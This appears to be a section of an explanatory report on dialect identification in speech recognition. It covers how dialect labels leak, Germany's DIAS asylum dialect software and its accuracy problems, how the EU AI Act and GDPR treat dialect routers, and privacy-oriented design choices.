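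A company can keep a speaker's dialect label without meaning to. A server log that records which specialist model handled a request effectively records the label too. So does a predicted dialect token, a downloaded language pack or a setting that synchronises across a user's devices. Once a label is linked to an account, the company could use it for advertising, sell it or have to hand it to the authorities.

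Deleting a speaker's dialect label doesn't protect privacy much if the company keeps the audio, because anyone with the recordings can run a dialect identifier on them. A general model without labels is therefore not automatically more private. The Arabic and Chinese experiments described earlier identified dialects from the numerical output of a recogniser's frozen encoder, so that output can reveal a speaker's dialect even without the audio.

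### The German asylum office's dialect software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses a dialect identifier called DIAS to help check where asylum seekers come from. It introduced the system in 2017. According to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, the office was under pressure after Franco A., a German far-right extremist, had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* reported that the government's commissioner for refugee management said at the launch that the new technology would have exposed him.

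Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes how DIAS works. Staff use it for applicants over 14 whose identity documents are missing or look suspicious. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two to three minutes in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with statistical models of each dialect and reports probabilities, for example 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi Arabic. If the result contradicts the applicant's account, the interviewer can ask more pointed questions at the hearing.

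DIAS covers five Arabic dialect groups as well as Dari and Farsi. BAMF added Pashto in 2022 and dropped it in April 2023. BAMF gives the recognition rate as "up to 85%", which is neither an average nor a figure for each dialect.

Even if DIAS were 85% accurate, it would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 applicants are truthful and that every wrong label contradicts the applicant's account. DIAS would then contradict about 143 truthful people. If it also contradicted all 50 untruthful applicants, about three quarters of the people it contradicted would still be truthful. These shares are invented, but the problem arises whenever most applicants are honest.

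The most specific technical criticism comes from the linguist Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, the source of most of DIAS's training data. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he called it "pretty much hopeless" to draw sharp lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto, though he added that he is no expert on these languages. His objection applies less to the Arabic groups, which are broader, but people from border regions or with long migration histories may not fit those either. Verfassungsblog points out that BAMF uses DIAS when someone's origin is in doubt. These may be the people the software classifies least reliably.

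BAMF replies that DIAS only supports a decision that humans make from several sources. When BAMF announced the tests, a spokeswoman said that officials would also consider documents and an expert opinion (*Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017)). However, BAMF could not tell Verfassungsblog's contributor how much weight the result gets in the final decision, and applicants without documents may have little other evidence. AlgorithmWatch reports that the software has strongly influenced some cases.

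As of June 2026, DIAS was still in use and no court case about it was pending. BAMF last properly checked the quality of the training data in 2023. A German university evaluated the system in 2024, but the results remain unpublished. AlgorithmWatch lists Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as partners in a planned pilot, though Germany is still the only country using such software beyond the pilot stage.

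For speech products, the case shows that recordings can be used for something very different from their original purpose. The Linguistic Data Consortium supplies speech collections for research, and people who contributed to them may not have expected to help check asylum claims. A wrong label is also much more serious in an asylum hearing, where it can make a truthful person look like a liar, than in a dictation app, where it may add a few errors to a message.

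### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "biometric categorisation systems", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as AI systems that assign people to categories based on their biometric data. *Recital 16*, part of the Act's explanatory text, lists language and membership of a national minority among the possible categories. A system that identifies a speaker's dialect from their voice therefore seems to fit the basic definition.

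The voice features are less certain to count as biometric data. The Act's definition covers data that software derives from physical or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires that the data can identify a particular person, which a dialect score cannot do. Under *Recital 14*, the Act's term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers the Act's term broader.

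The definition excludes a function that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". *Recital 16* explains this exclusion differently, in terms of whether the feature can be used without the main service and whether a company has added it to get around the rules. Its examples are filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own face or let social network users alter their pictures.

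A dialect router inside a dictation app easily meets the recital's test because it only chooses a recogniser. The definition's wording is harder to satisfy, because a regulator could doubt that identifying the dialect is strictly necessary if one general model works almost as well. The case for the exception is therefore strongest where routing brings a large, measured improvement. No EU court appears to have ruled on such a router, so a company can't be sure which reading would prevail.

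Even without the exception, a router would probably be legal, because dialect is not among the traits listed in *Article 5*. The article bans biometric categorisation that infers someone's race, political, religious or philosophical views, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. But according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, the Commission's guidelines give inferring race from someone's voice as an example of what the ban covers. A product that detects "African American English" to choose a recogniser is much safer legally than one that uses the result to record that a customer is Black. The ban also exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, which would help developers who use a dialect identifier only to select training recordings.

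"High-risk" systems fall between the banned and the ordinary uses, and must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. *Annex III* lists biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk. The Act's recitals link these attributes to the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin but not language. A router could therefore be high-risk if its labels amount to ethnic categories and the ancillary exception doesn't apply.

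DIAS doesn't qualify for that exception, because an asylum office is not a commercial service and classifying the speaker is the software's whole purpose. It probably counts as high-risk anyway, since *Annex III* also covers systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions a further grace period for some existing systems.

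### Data protection

Under the GDPR, a dialect label linked to an identifiable user is personal data, whether the user chose it or software guessed it. The company needs a legal basis for using the label, must state the purpose and may not keep it longer than that purpose requires. Users can ask to see the label and have it corrected.

Stricter rules apply to data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. A company can normally process such data only with explicit consent or under a few exceptions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules can cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A label for an ethnic minority's dialect is a much clearer case than a choice of "English (UK)", which it would be odd to treat as sensitive every time.

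| How the label arises | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The user picks it from a menu | not biometric categorisation | personal data, sensitive if it reveals ethnic origin |
| Software infers it from location | not biometric categorisation | the same, and the location is personal data too |
| Software guesses it from the voice to choose a recogniser | probably allowed, but the ancillary exception is untested | the same, and the recording is personal data too |
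| Software uses the voice to infer race | banned, with narrow exceptions | sensitive data |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments widened the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias. A company may therefore find it easier to justify collecting ethnicity data for a fairness test than keeping it in every customer's profile.

### Five design choices

Running the dialect identifier and the speech recogniser on the user's device keeps the audio and the dialect label off the company's servers, which makes them much harder for others to reuse. This lowers accuracy, because a phone has room for only small models, with perhaps one or two for specific dialects. The developer also sees fewer of the system's mistakes. For short messages and private dictation, the privacy may well be worth a small loss in accuracy.

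Discarding the label after each request limits what a company can leak or sell. But the software then has to identify the dialect every time, which works badly for short commands. The company also can't check whether users of some dialects get worse transcripts. To find out, the company could measure error rates on recordings from paid volunteers who agree to be labelled. That seems better than storing a label for everyone, provided the volunteers speak to the machine as ordinary users do.

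Neutral names, such as "Voice model 3", are harder to judge. They don't reveal a user's ethnicity to someone who sees the screen, and they avoid names that a community dislikes. But they don't help users decide which model to choose, and they hide a variety that its speakers may want to see recognised. Hutchinson and colleagues want explicit documentation of whether products for Australia support Aboriginal English. A developer could use community-approved names in the documentation and let users choose a model by comparing transcripts of their own speech.

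A visible override lets people correct a wrong guess, or switch when they move from a work email to a message home. It also partly answers Choi and Choi's objection to treating people as examples of a category. But many people either never open the settings or choose the wrong entry, as Google found with its language menu. Displaying a guess can also offend people or reveal their dialect to others who use the device. The software could show a plain option such as "change how my speech is recognised" and name a dialect only after the user opens it.

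A general model for people who decline a label is the most important of the five in law, because consent under the GDPR is valid only if people can refuse without detriment. It also serves speakers of unlisted dialects and people who shift their style. Maintaining it alongside specialist models costs more than maintaining the specialists alone, and a company might neglect it once most users have moved to them. Speakers of the worst-served dialects would then have to choose between accepting a label and getting a poor transcript, so their consent would hardly be free. To prevent this, the company would have to keep testing the general model on every dialect and improving it for the people who still use it.
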